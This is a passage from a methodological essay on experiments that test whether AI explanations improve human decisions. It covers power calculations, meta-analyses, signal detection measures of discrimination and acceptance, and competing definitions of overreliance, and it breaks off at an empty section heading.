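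On the book reviews, the pattern for the AI's errors reversed. When the AI was wrong, people with one-sided explanations did 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and suggest that participants learned to be wary of it. Participants' own accounts fit this. Of those who described their approach to the book reviews, 30 percent said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent for beer reviews and 11 percent for LSAT questions. But people without explanations saw the same mistakes and had the same chance to learn from them, so wariness can explain why the explanations did no harm, but not why they helped. The AI got only eight book reviews wrong, so one or two unusual reviews might be the reason.

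### How much a null result rules out

When a difference is not statistically significant, a confidence interval helps to show whether the explanation has almost no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one. On the beer reviews, participants' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points with confidence alone and 6 points with one-sided explanations. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

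√(5²/100 + 6²/100) ≈ 0.8 points.

The difference was −1 point, so the 95 percent interval runs from about −2.5 to +0.5. The explanation may have lowered accuracy by a couple of points or raised it by half a point, but a gain of several points is very unlikely. Advice with confidence had raised accuracy by seven points, so the explanation added little at best.

The results for the other two tasks rule out less. The same calculation, using spreads from Schemmer and colleagues, gives ranges of roughly −0.3 to +3.3 points for book reviews and −4.5 to +2.5 points for LSAT questions. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a three-point gain on book reviews, which could well be worth having.

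Researchers can work out in advance what they will be able to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the difference must be at least about

2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of participants' scores and *n* is the number of people in each group. For the beer reviews this is 2.2 points. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 470 people per group. On the LSAT questions, where scores varied much more, even 100 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of about five points.

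It also helps to decide beforehand what size of benefit would be too small to matter. If an explanation has to add two points to justify the space it takes up, the beer-review result is a clear negative and the book-review result is inconclusive. Lukassen and colleagues use a Bayesian version of this idea, in which an effect is negligible if it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by something between 0.84 and 1.20. They accept that an explanation makes no practical difference only if at least 95 percent of the probability lies in that range. In their first experiment, only 35 percent did, which does not show that the texts were useless, although they state without qualification in the abstract that the texts did not improve accuracy.

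All these intervals also account only for variation among participants, not among cases. If the effect of an explanation varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 10 points, using fifty reviews adds a standard error of 10/√50, or 1.4 points, and the interval for the beer reviews widens to about −4 to +2. For the eight reviews on which the AI was wrong, the same variation alone gives a margin of about seven points either way, which recruiting more people to judge those reviews would not reduce.

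A statistical model can take account of both people and cases. One suitable form is

log-odds of a correct answer = *α* + *βE* + *γW* + *δEW* + person + case + (case's own response to *E*),

where *E* is 1 if the participant sees the explanation and *W* is 1 if the AI is wrong. The effect of the explanation is *β* when the AI is right and *β* + *δ* when it is wrong. The "person" and "case" terms allow for skill and difficulty. The last term is easy to leave out, but it matters most here. If every group sees the same cases, their difficulty affects all groups alike, while differences in how much the explanation helps on each case do not cancel.

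The best remedy is to use more cases. If each physician reads 20 X-rays, researchers can draw those 20 at random from a pool of 200, with the AI's errors spread across the pool. The result then depends much less on a few unusual X-rays.

### Running the experiment

Researchers have to decide whether participants answer before they see the AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's answer from the start, and acknowledge that this makes it hard to think independently because people tend to cling to the first answer they see. Layout may matter too. For the reviews, the explanation appeared on the text itself, and participants more often used the AI's answer as a starting point. For the LSAT questions, all the AI's information was in a separate panel, and more participants used it to check an answer they had already reached. The tasks differed in other ways, so layout may not explain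 the difference.

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's separates those who followed the AI from those who already agreed with it. But it also takes longer and changes the task, since someone who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it. It is safest to use the order that people will use at work. If physicians will see the AI's box as soon as the film opens, an experiment in which they diagnose first tests a different task. Either way, the order has to be the same in every group.

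Immediate feedback may also leave an explanation less to add, because it teaches people how reliable the AI is, which the explanation is supposed to do too. Participants in this experiment learned after every case whether they had been right, and some changed their approach. One person stopped following the AI's advice after two wrong answers, while another made several mistakes alone and then followed the AI every time. Physicians seldom get such feedback. Within each task, everyone also saw the cases in the same order, so an early run of AI errors would have made all the groups wary together. Randomizing the order for each participant would avoid this.

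Payment should reward good decisions, not agreement with the AI. On the reviews, participants earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90 percent or $1 for accuracy above 95 percent. Someone who always copied the AI would have earned $2.10, and someone with 46 of 50 right would have earned $2.80. The LSAT bonuses were less well designed, because they began at 30, 50 and 85 percent accuracy and copying the AI was enough to reach the first two thresholds.

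*Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of payment in such studies, finds that performance bonuses are the most common kind. Some studies instead pay a fixed bonus, which gives people no reason to check anything. Performance bonuses can also fail to motivate people. Shymanski and colleagues first paid for each chess puzzle solved without a mistake, but found in a pilot that players stopped trying after making one. They then deducted a fifth of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake.

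The choice of participants limits what the result applies to. Online workers are cheap and suit tasks such as judging reviews, but Bansal and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to experts making serious decisions. Experts can check an explanation against what they know, but they may also need it less. If the intended users are physicians, the main experiment needs physicians, even if there are few of them and each has to read many films. Students can help test the instructions.

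When experts are scarce, the same people can work both with and without the explanation. This takes fewer participants because comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill. But they may carry over what they learned. A physician who has seen 20 explained films may read the next 20 unexplained ones differently, which would hide a real benefit. Varying the order helps but does not fully solve this, so separate groups are better when there are enough participants.

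Researchers should also record the time spent on each case. Bansal and colleagues report averages of about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for an LSAT question, but they did not test whether explanations made people faster. They may have, since among participants who mentioned using the explanations, 27 percent on beer reviews and 32 percent on book reviews said that the highlights helped them read more quickly. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged but saves a third of the time is useful. If people save time by skipping the part of the text that contradicts the AI, comparing the cases where its advice was right with those where it was wrong should reveal this.

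Finally, researchers should set the rules for excluding participants before they see the results. Excluding people before assigning them to groups is safest, as this experiment did with a short screening test. The experiment also removed people who typically took under two seconds per review or gave every review the same label. These rules are sensible, but explanations can make people faster. If the speed rule then removes more people from one group than from another, the groups are no longer comparable.

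### How the baseline decides the answer in pooled evidence

Three meta-analyses combine results from many experiments by expressing each as a standardised difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Schemmer and colleagues pooled nine articles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers, both with and without explanations. The most recent, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 27 articles.

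| Analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with AI advice without explanation | Compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | – |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | – | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Haag | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | – |

The brackets give 95 percent intervals. The gain is medium-sized in all three analyses when the comparison is with people working alone, but it nearly disappears when the comparison is with the same kind of advice without an explanation. On average, the combination does worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Neither the first column nor the last isolates the effect of the explanation, though a company could quote the first as evidence that its explanations work, and a critic could quote the last as evidence that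 they do not.

The middle column is the relevant one, and its two estimates agree well. Haag's estimate of 0.09 would be half a percentage point on the beer reviews, where scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and a little over one point on the LSAT questions.

Schemmer and colleagues had little data for this comparison, with only 11 results and 999 observations. They also counted confidence scores as explanations, so two of the 11 results are about confidence scores, and the experiment by Bansal and colleagues is missing because its baseline group saw them. They would expect the true effect in a new study to fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so we can't infer much about any particular explanation from their average.

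Vaccaro and colleagues tested explanations indirectly, by comparing results from experiments with and without them. People working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, a difference well within chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the results being compared came from different experiments, with different tasks, people and AI systems. If researchers tend to add explanations to harder tasks, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task and the division of labour. A comparison across experiments is not strong enough to support that suggestion, although the better-controlled comparisons in the middle column do not give much reason for optimism about explanations either.

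Their clearest finding is that the result depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in their data used the same procedure on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Whether people and the AI make the same errors could also matter.

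The gain over people alone was also larger when the same people worked with and without the AI (0.74) than when researchers compared separate groups (0.52). Practice may have inflated the larger figure if people usually worked alone first, but the kinds of task may also have differed. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies with large gains over people alone were more likely to be published, but no such signs for the comparison with the better of person and AI.

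Haag compared AI advice with and without explanations in 7,706 participants, using only experiments with separate groups. The estimated effect of adding explanations was 0.09, but this combines comparisons against baseline groups that saw confidence scores, which are more demanding, with comparisons against groups that did not. The effect was 0.11 for feature highlights and similar methods, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

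Haag also rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. The most common problems were unclear methods of assigning people to groups, exclusions after assignment and the lack of an analysis plan made in advance. The effect was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in those with a high risk. Leaving out the high-risk studies lowers the overall estimate to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is no longer statistically significant. Only four studies had a high risk, so the trend is only suggestive. The trend did not appear in the comparison with people alone, where the low-risk studies found the larger gain.

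A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.09. Groups of 100 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or larger. Most experiments with the right baseline will therefore find no significant difference, whether explanations have a small average benefit or none.

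## Telling better judgement from greater willingness to accept

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people accept more advice, if the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gives a yes-or-no answer on 100 chest X-rays and is right on 80. A physician decides whether to accept each answer, seeing either no explanation or one of two invented ones.

| What the physician sees | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
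|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 70% | 40% | 68% |
| Advice with explanation A | 85% | 60% | 76% |
| Advice with explanation B | 77.5% | 30% | 76% |

Explanations A and B each raise her accuracy by eight percentage points. With A, she accepts more of both the right and the wrong advice, while with B she accepts more of the right advice and less of the wrong. If an experiment reported only accuracy, A and B would look equally good, and both would look worse than accepting all the advice unread, which scores 80 percent.

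Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person accepts, *F* the share of wrong advice, and *m* the AI's accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the correct answer, so

accuracy = *mH* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *F*).

If an explanation raises *H* and *F* by the same amount *x*, accuracy changes by (2*m* − 1)*x*. When the AI is right 80 percent of the time, raising both acceptance rates by ten points raises accuracy by six points. The same increase has no effect on accuracy when the AI is right half the time, and lowers it by four points when the AI is right 30 percent of the time.

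In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately, and some saw written explanations. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI judged 75 percent of the cars correctly, following it more often was enough to produce a gain.

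Showing people the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications had a similar effect. People followed the advice more when they saw that the two conclusions agreed, but agreement did not indicate that the AI was correct, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether its conclusions agreed or not. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change people's decisions.

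### Cases where the person and the AI first disagree

Acceptance rates also include cases in which the person already agreed with the AI, and these can make poor judgement look good. The physician in the earlier example is right on 80 of 100 films, and her errors are independent of those of an equally accurate AI. She tosses a coin for each of the 32 films on which they disagree. Her final answer matches the AI's on 72 of the 80 films where it is right and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. She therefore accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong, even though she has no ability to judge the advice. The gap arises because her own reading of the films agrees with the AI more often when the AI is right.

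To remove this effect, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer before they see the advice and another one afterwards. They then calculate two measures from the cases of initial disagreement:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
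- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

The coin-tossing physician scores 50 percent on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100 percent on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. On yes-or-no questions, the two scores of anyone who can't tell good advice from bad will add up to about 100 percent, however often they switch. A high score on one measure is therefore little evidence of good judgement until it is added to the other.

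The measures leave out all cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, so they don't count the times an explanation helps someone notice a mistake the AI also made. Both measures also score reliance by how the decision turned out, which is open to other objections.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. After giving a first answer, 100 people saw only the AI's answer, while the other 99 also saw LIME's highlights of the words that had influenced it.

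| | Answer alone | Answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Sum | 101.5% | 108.4% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In the group without highlights, people kept 71.9 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 70.4 percent of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two figures together suggest that they mostly kept their answers whether the AI was right or wrong.

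The highlights raised relative AI reliance by nine points (p = .05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (p = .54). The researchers conclude that people did not simply rely on the AI more, since that would have lowered self-reliance significantly. But the reported test implies a 95 percent interval of about −10 to +5 points for the change in self-reliance, so a loss as large as the gain is possible.

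The change in accuracy is better evidence for their conclusion. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after one group saw advice with highlights and fell by 1.6 points after the other saw advice alone (p = .02). The AI was wrong on half of the reviews, so switching more often at random would not have raised accuracy. But about two-fifths of the difference between these changes arises because the group with highlights happened to start with lower accuracy, and the groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly.

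The trade-off has been clearer when explanations show similar cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown examples accepted the AI's advice more often both when they should have and when they shouldn't have. Relative AI reliance, which measures the first, was 0.3 to 32.9 percent higher with examples than with marked features alone (99 percent interval). Relative self-reliance, which falls when people accept advice they should reject, was 1.0 to 24.6 percent lower with examples than with no explanation (95 percent interval).

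### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, measures discrimination and acceptance tendency separately. Suppose each piece of advice looks more or less right to the physician. Correct advice looks better on average, but some wrong advice looks better than some correct advice. She accepts any advice that looks right enough to pass a certain threshold.

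In the simplest version of the model, the impressions of right and of wrong advice follow two bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for signals in general. The threshold's distance from the midpoint between the centres is *c*. The model then predicts

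*H* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and *F* = Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Writing *z* for the inverse of Φ and solving for the two unknowns gives

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A *d*′ of 0 means that the person accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative *c* means a general readiness to accept, and a positive *c* a general reluctance. For the invented X-ray example, the formulas give these values:

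| What the physician sees | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Advice with explanation A | 0.78 | −0.64 |
| Advice with explanation B | 1.28 | −0.12 |

Explanation A lowers her threshold without changing her discrimination, while Explanation B improves her discrimination and barely moves the threshold. Subtracting *F* from *H* would have suggested that A made her slightly worse at judging advice, since the difference shrinks from 30 points to 25. Under the model, this drop is a side effect of acceptance rates bunching up as they approach 100 percent. That interpretation depends on the bell curves, which researchers usually assume without checking.

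Small numbers of cases can make *z*(*H*) infinite. This happens, for example, if a participant sees four pieces of right advice and accepts them all, because *H* is then 1. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also recommends, adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of cases, so four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.9.

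Readers also have to check what a paper counts as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts errors that people correct, which leaves *d*′ the same but reverses the sign of *c*. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applies the formulas to the task itself. Its 290 participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present, and a hit meant spotting a theme that was present. Accuracy and *d*′ did not differ significantly between groups. But compared with people working alone, *c* was 0.19 lower for people who saw an AI's recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Both groups needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. This side effect of the advice did not show up in average accuracy. It differs from a greater willingness to accept the AI's advice, because the AI could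 also recommend answering "no".

The values of *d*′ and *c* depend on whether researchers calculate them from all cases or only from those with an initial disagreement. For the coin-tossing physician, *d*′ is 1.03 over all films and 0 over the 32 disagreements. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, *H* is relative AI reliance and *F* is 100 percent minus relative self-reliance. There, *d*′ was 0.04 with the answer alone and 0.23 with highlights, while *c* fell from 0.56 to 0.40. Both the rise in *d*′ and the fall in *c* increase relative AI reliance.

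Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, looked at cases where people disagreed with an AI, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, including diagnoses of skin cancer and the reviews from Lai and Tan and from Bansal and colleagues. On average, people adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, so people were poor judges of the advice and reluctant to take it.

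They compared this with a procedure in which nobody takes advice. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the disagreements where it was right and 53 percent of those where it was wrong, which gives a *d*′ of 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. This procedure was 4.45 points more accurate than giving people advice. Discrimination was nearly the same under both procedures, so almost all of the gain must have come from siding with the AI more often, which raised accuracy because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Accuracy can therefore rise by a sizeable amount with hardly any improvement in judgement, although these are rough calculations from pooled averages.

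Berger and colleagues also analysed 16 conditions with explanations or similar help, and found no clear pattern in either *d*′ or *c*. This result is weaker than one would expect from the size of the dataset. In 15 of the 16 conditions, participants answered only once, so the researchers had to infer how often people switched by comparing them with a separate group that worked without AI. Several conditions did not show the AI's answer, and one added only a statement of the AI's accuracy.

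### Five ways to present a language model's answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* reports an experiment on questions that most participants could not answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer independently.

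Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, were correct. Four were right and four were wrong. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random for each person. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. Those who said they knew the solution immediately gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw one display:

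- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which the same model argued both for and against it

The one-sided explanations were persuasive by design. The researchers told the model to explain why the answer was correct even when it was not.

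| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

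The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. Another table in the paper gives rates that differ from these by up to 1.4 points. Using them would change *d*′ and *c* slightly.

Traces and two-sided explanations led to the same accuracy. Half of the answers were wrong, and accepting more answers indiscriminately could not have raised accuracy, so the equal accuracy means that the two groups told right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But people with traces rejected fewer right answers and accepted more wrong ones than people with two-sided explanations did.

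Traces and two-sided explanations would therefore no longer tie if the AI were more or less accurate. If people kept the same acceptance rates with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, they would be 72 percent accurate with traces and 66 percent with two-sided explanations. With an AI that was right 20 percent of the time, they would be 52 percent accurate with traces and 56 percent with two-sided explanations. People would probably adjust their rates after a while, though. Accuracy is also the wrong measure to compare where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

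### Whether the traces only persuaded people

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. In their view, only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper's figures don't support this conclusion for traces. People accepted wrong answers about as often with traces (54.0 percent) as without them (54.2 percent), but they accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers. If traces had only made people more willing to accept answers, *d*′ would have stayed at 0.16, and people who accepted 75 percent of the right answers would have accepted about 70 percent of the wrong ones. Instead, *d*′ rose to 0.57, slightly higher than with two-sided explanations.

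The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since people who saw them did accept more wrong answers. But the increase was only four points, and pure persuasion would have produced an increase of about 14 points. People who saw summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, so two-sided explanations were not the only kind that helped.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure in the paper's title, *false trust*, which Palod and colleagues define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their results, false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3 percent, followed by 43.9 percent with one-sided explanations, 43.6 with summaries, 41.9 with traces and 40.9 with two-sided explanations. Yet they write that traces and one-sided explanations increased it compared with the answer alone. Those two displays did increase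 the share of all answers that people accepted, from 57.3 percent with the answer alone to 64.5 percent with traces and 66.0 percent with one-sided explanations.

With traces, *c* could fall even if people kept the same standards, so the lower *c* isn't enough to support the claim of persuasion. The model measures *c* from the midpoint between the two curves. If right answers come to look more convincing while wrong answers look the same, the midpoint moves up, and a person who keeps the same threshold gets a *c* that is lower by half the rise in *d*′. With traces, *d*′ rose by 0.42 and *c* fell by 0.20, which is almost exactly half. Researchers should report the two acceptance rates along with *d*′ and *c*, because a shift in *c* is easy to misread.

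Participants' ratings of the traces support the claim better. After each judgement, participants said whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the trace helpful 56.5 percent of the time, less often than any other display. They called the one-sided explanation helpful 83.0 percent of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. Participants accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6 percent when they did not, but their judgements were right less often when they called it helpful (55.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent).

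These figures imply that people who found the trace helpful accepted roughly 89 percent of the right answers and 84 percent of the wrong ones. People who did not find it helpful accepted about 53 percent of the right answers and 22 percent of the wrong ones. A convincing trace may therefore have stopped people from scrutinizing the answer, while an unconvincing one gave them a useful warning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

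None of these differences is secure. The paper gives no significance tests or intervals for them, even though it describes the supposed increase in false trust as significant. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Treating these judgements as independent gives the following 95 percent intervals:

| Comparison | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, traces against answer alone | +15 points | +2 to +27 |
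| Wrong answers accepted, traces against two-sided explanations | +7 points | −7 to +21 |
| *d*′, traces against answer alone | +0.42 | −0.09 to +0.92 |
| *d*′, two-sided explanations against answer alone | +0.38 | −0.12 to +0.88 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and half of the problems were the same for everyone. The experiment can't show that either traces or two-sided explanations improved discrimination, and it gives no reason to think that one improved it more than the other. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 in *d*′ would require at least 80 people per group, each judging eight answers.

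The breakdown by familiarity rests on even fewer judgements, possibly as few as 13 for some percentages. When participants said they knew the solution immediately, they were most accurate with the answer alone (80.0 percent) and least accurate with two-sided explanations (61.5 percent). Arguments against the answer may have unsettled people who already knew it was right. When participants thought they could solve the problem given time, they were most accurate with two-sided explanations, at 64.0 percent against 47.4 percent for the answer alone. When they could not solve it at all, they were most accurate with traces, at 58.9 percent against 46.7.

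### Different measures in different studies

Such results are hard to compare across experiments because researchers measure reliance differently. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, 16 report accuracy, 13 overreliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and eight underreliance. Eight report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer.

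The review sorts the experiments by three views of what reliance is. The *traditional* view, which ten experiments take, compares the final decision with the advice. The *appropriateness* view, also with ten, is that of Schemmer and colleagues. The *dominance* view, with two, asks whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm. The same behaviour can get quite different labels:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
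|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |

When a physician corrects a mistake by following correct AI advice, this counts as appropriate reliance under one definition and as "overreliance" under another.

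The term "overreliance" can refer to different measures, even within one paper. Raees and Papangelis use it in the usual sense in their main text, but in their appendix they calculate it as the number of right first answers that people changed to wrong ones, divided by all cases of initial disagreement. The coin-tossing physician ends up with the AI's answer on 12 of the 20 films it gets wrong, so her overreliance in the usual sense is 60 percent. She changed a right answer to a wrong one in eight of 32 disagreements, so the appendix formula gives 25 percent. Subtracting her relative self-reliance from 100 percent gives a third figure, 50 percent. A reader who saw these figures in separate papers could easily think they described different physicians.

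Attempts to improve reliance have had equally mixed effects. Raees and Papangelis count seven experiments with a positive effect, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. They list second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice, among the methods that helped. They list explanations that use examples or mark features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, among those with no effect. The negative influences include harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, which are circumstances more than methods, so the tally does not rank the methods.

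Some of the successes may also depend on what the researchers measured. The review lists 13 experiments that report overreliance, five of which do not report underreliance. Those five include an experiment on cognitive forcing and the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, both of which the review counts as positive. An intervention that only made people warier of the AI would also reduce overreliance, so readers can't tell whether people's judgement improved unless they also know how often people accepted correct advice.

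Twenty of these 22 experiments could have provided the missing figures, because they had people answer before and after seeing the advice. On yes-or-no tasks, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. If researchers published how often each combination occurred in each group, readers could calculate any of these measures.

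## Finding out whether understanding or calibrated trust produced the gain

A physician who starts to accept more good advice and less bad advice may have learned something about pneumonia or something about the AI. If she only accepts more advice in general, she may have realised that the AI is more accurate than she thought, or she may find explained advice hard to refuse. The difference matters if the hospital replaces the AI, because her knowledge of pneumonia will still be useful while her knowledge of the old AI's weak spots may mislead her.

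### Four routes to a gain

| Route | Example | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the task better | She learns which shadows imitate pneumonia | She reads new films better without the AI |
| Knowing where the AI fails | She learns that it often misreads bedside films | She can say which films the AI will get wrong, and accepts less advice on them |
| Holding a more accurate overall level of trust | She thought the AI was right 60 percent of the time and now puts it at 80 percent, which is correct | Her estimate of its accuracy moves closer to the truth, and a plain statement of its accuracy has the same effect |
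| Deferring more | She finds explained advice harder to refuse | She accepts more right and more wrong advice, even from an inaccurate AI or with an uninformative explanation |

More accurate trust and greater deference both make people accept more advice from an accurate AI, so a single experiment may not distinguish them. Researchers can separate them by giving some participants a less accurate AI. If explanations help people gauge the AI, they should increase acceptance of the accurate AI's advice and reduce acceptance of the less accurate AI's advice. If explanations only make people defer, acceptance should rise for both.

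An explanation can also help with one case without teaching anything lasting. Someone who follows the AI's drawn path through a maze can see whether it crosses a wall, but may learn nothing about mazes or about the AI. They are then better at telling right answers from wrong ones while the explanation is on the screen, but lose that improvement when it disappears. The temporary gain is still worth having, so an explanation can be useful even if people fail a later test of lasting knowledge.

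### Grading reliance by its outcome or by expected accuracy

The usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded reliance*. One of their two objections to it is that nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the result is known. A patient who chose the best doctor in the world did not choose badly just because the treatment failed.

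The other objection is that the same behaviour can count as right in one case and wrong in an identical one. Suppose two loan applications have the same features, and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although no one could have told the two applications apart.

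Their alternative is *strategy-graded reliance*, in which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts the advice when the AI is expected to be more accurate than they are, and rejects it otherwise. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and the AI 99.999 percent of the time, it is appropriate for a person who is unsure to follow the AI, even in the rare case when it is wrong.

The verdict depends on what information goes into the expectation. Someone who knows only their own and the AI's past accuracy should always follow whichever has been more accurate, and so cannot outperform it. Knowing something about the specific case can let them do better. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. People can also use the AI's recommendation. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a physician can readily accept its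 diagnoses of pneumonia and look harder at the X-rays it labels normal.

Fok and Weld illustrate the weakness of outcome grading by imagining an AI that labels only 10 percent of images correctly but always lets people tell whether it is right. Avery, who is right 80 percent of the time alone, reaches 82 percent with its help. Blake uses the AI in the same way but is right only 50 percent of the time alone, so reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent. Both have almost perfect outcome-graded reliance, because rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as appropriate even when the person's own answer is also wrong.

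The example shows that appropriate reliance is not the same as good performance, but it is not a reason to prefer strategy grading. Avery and Blake both use the best available strategy, so they would also get equal ratings under strategy grading. Neither kind of grading measures how well people do the work the AI leaves to them. Measures of reliance are still useful for explaining why performance changed.

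### Relying too often and relying on the wrong cases

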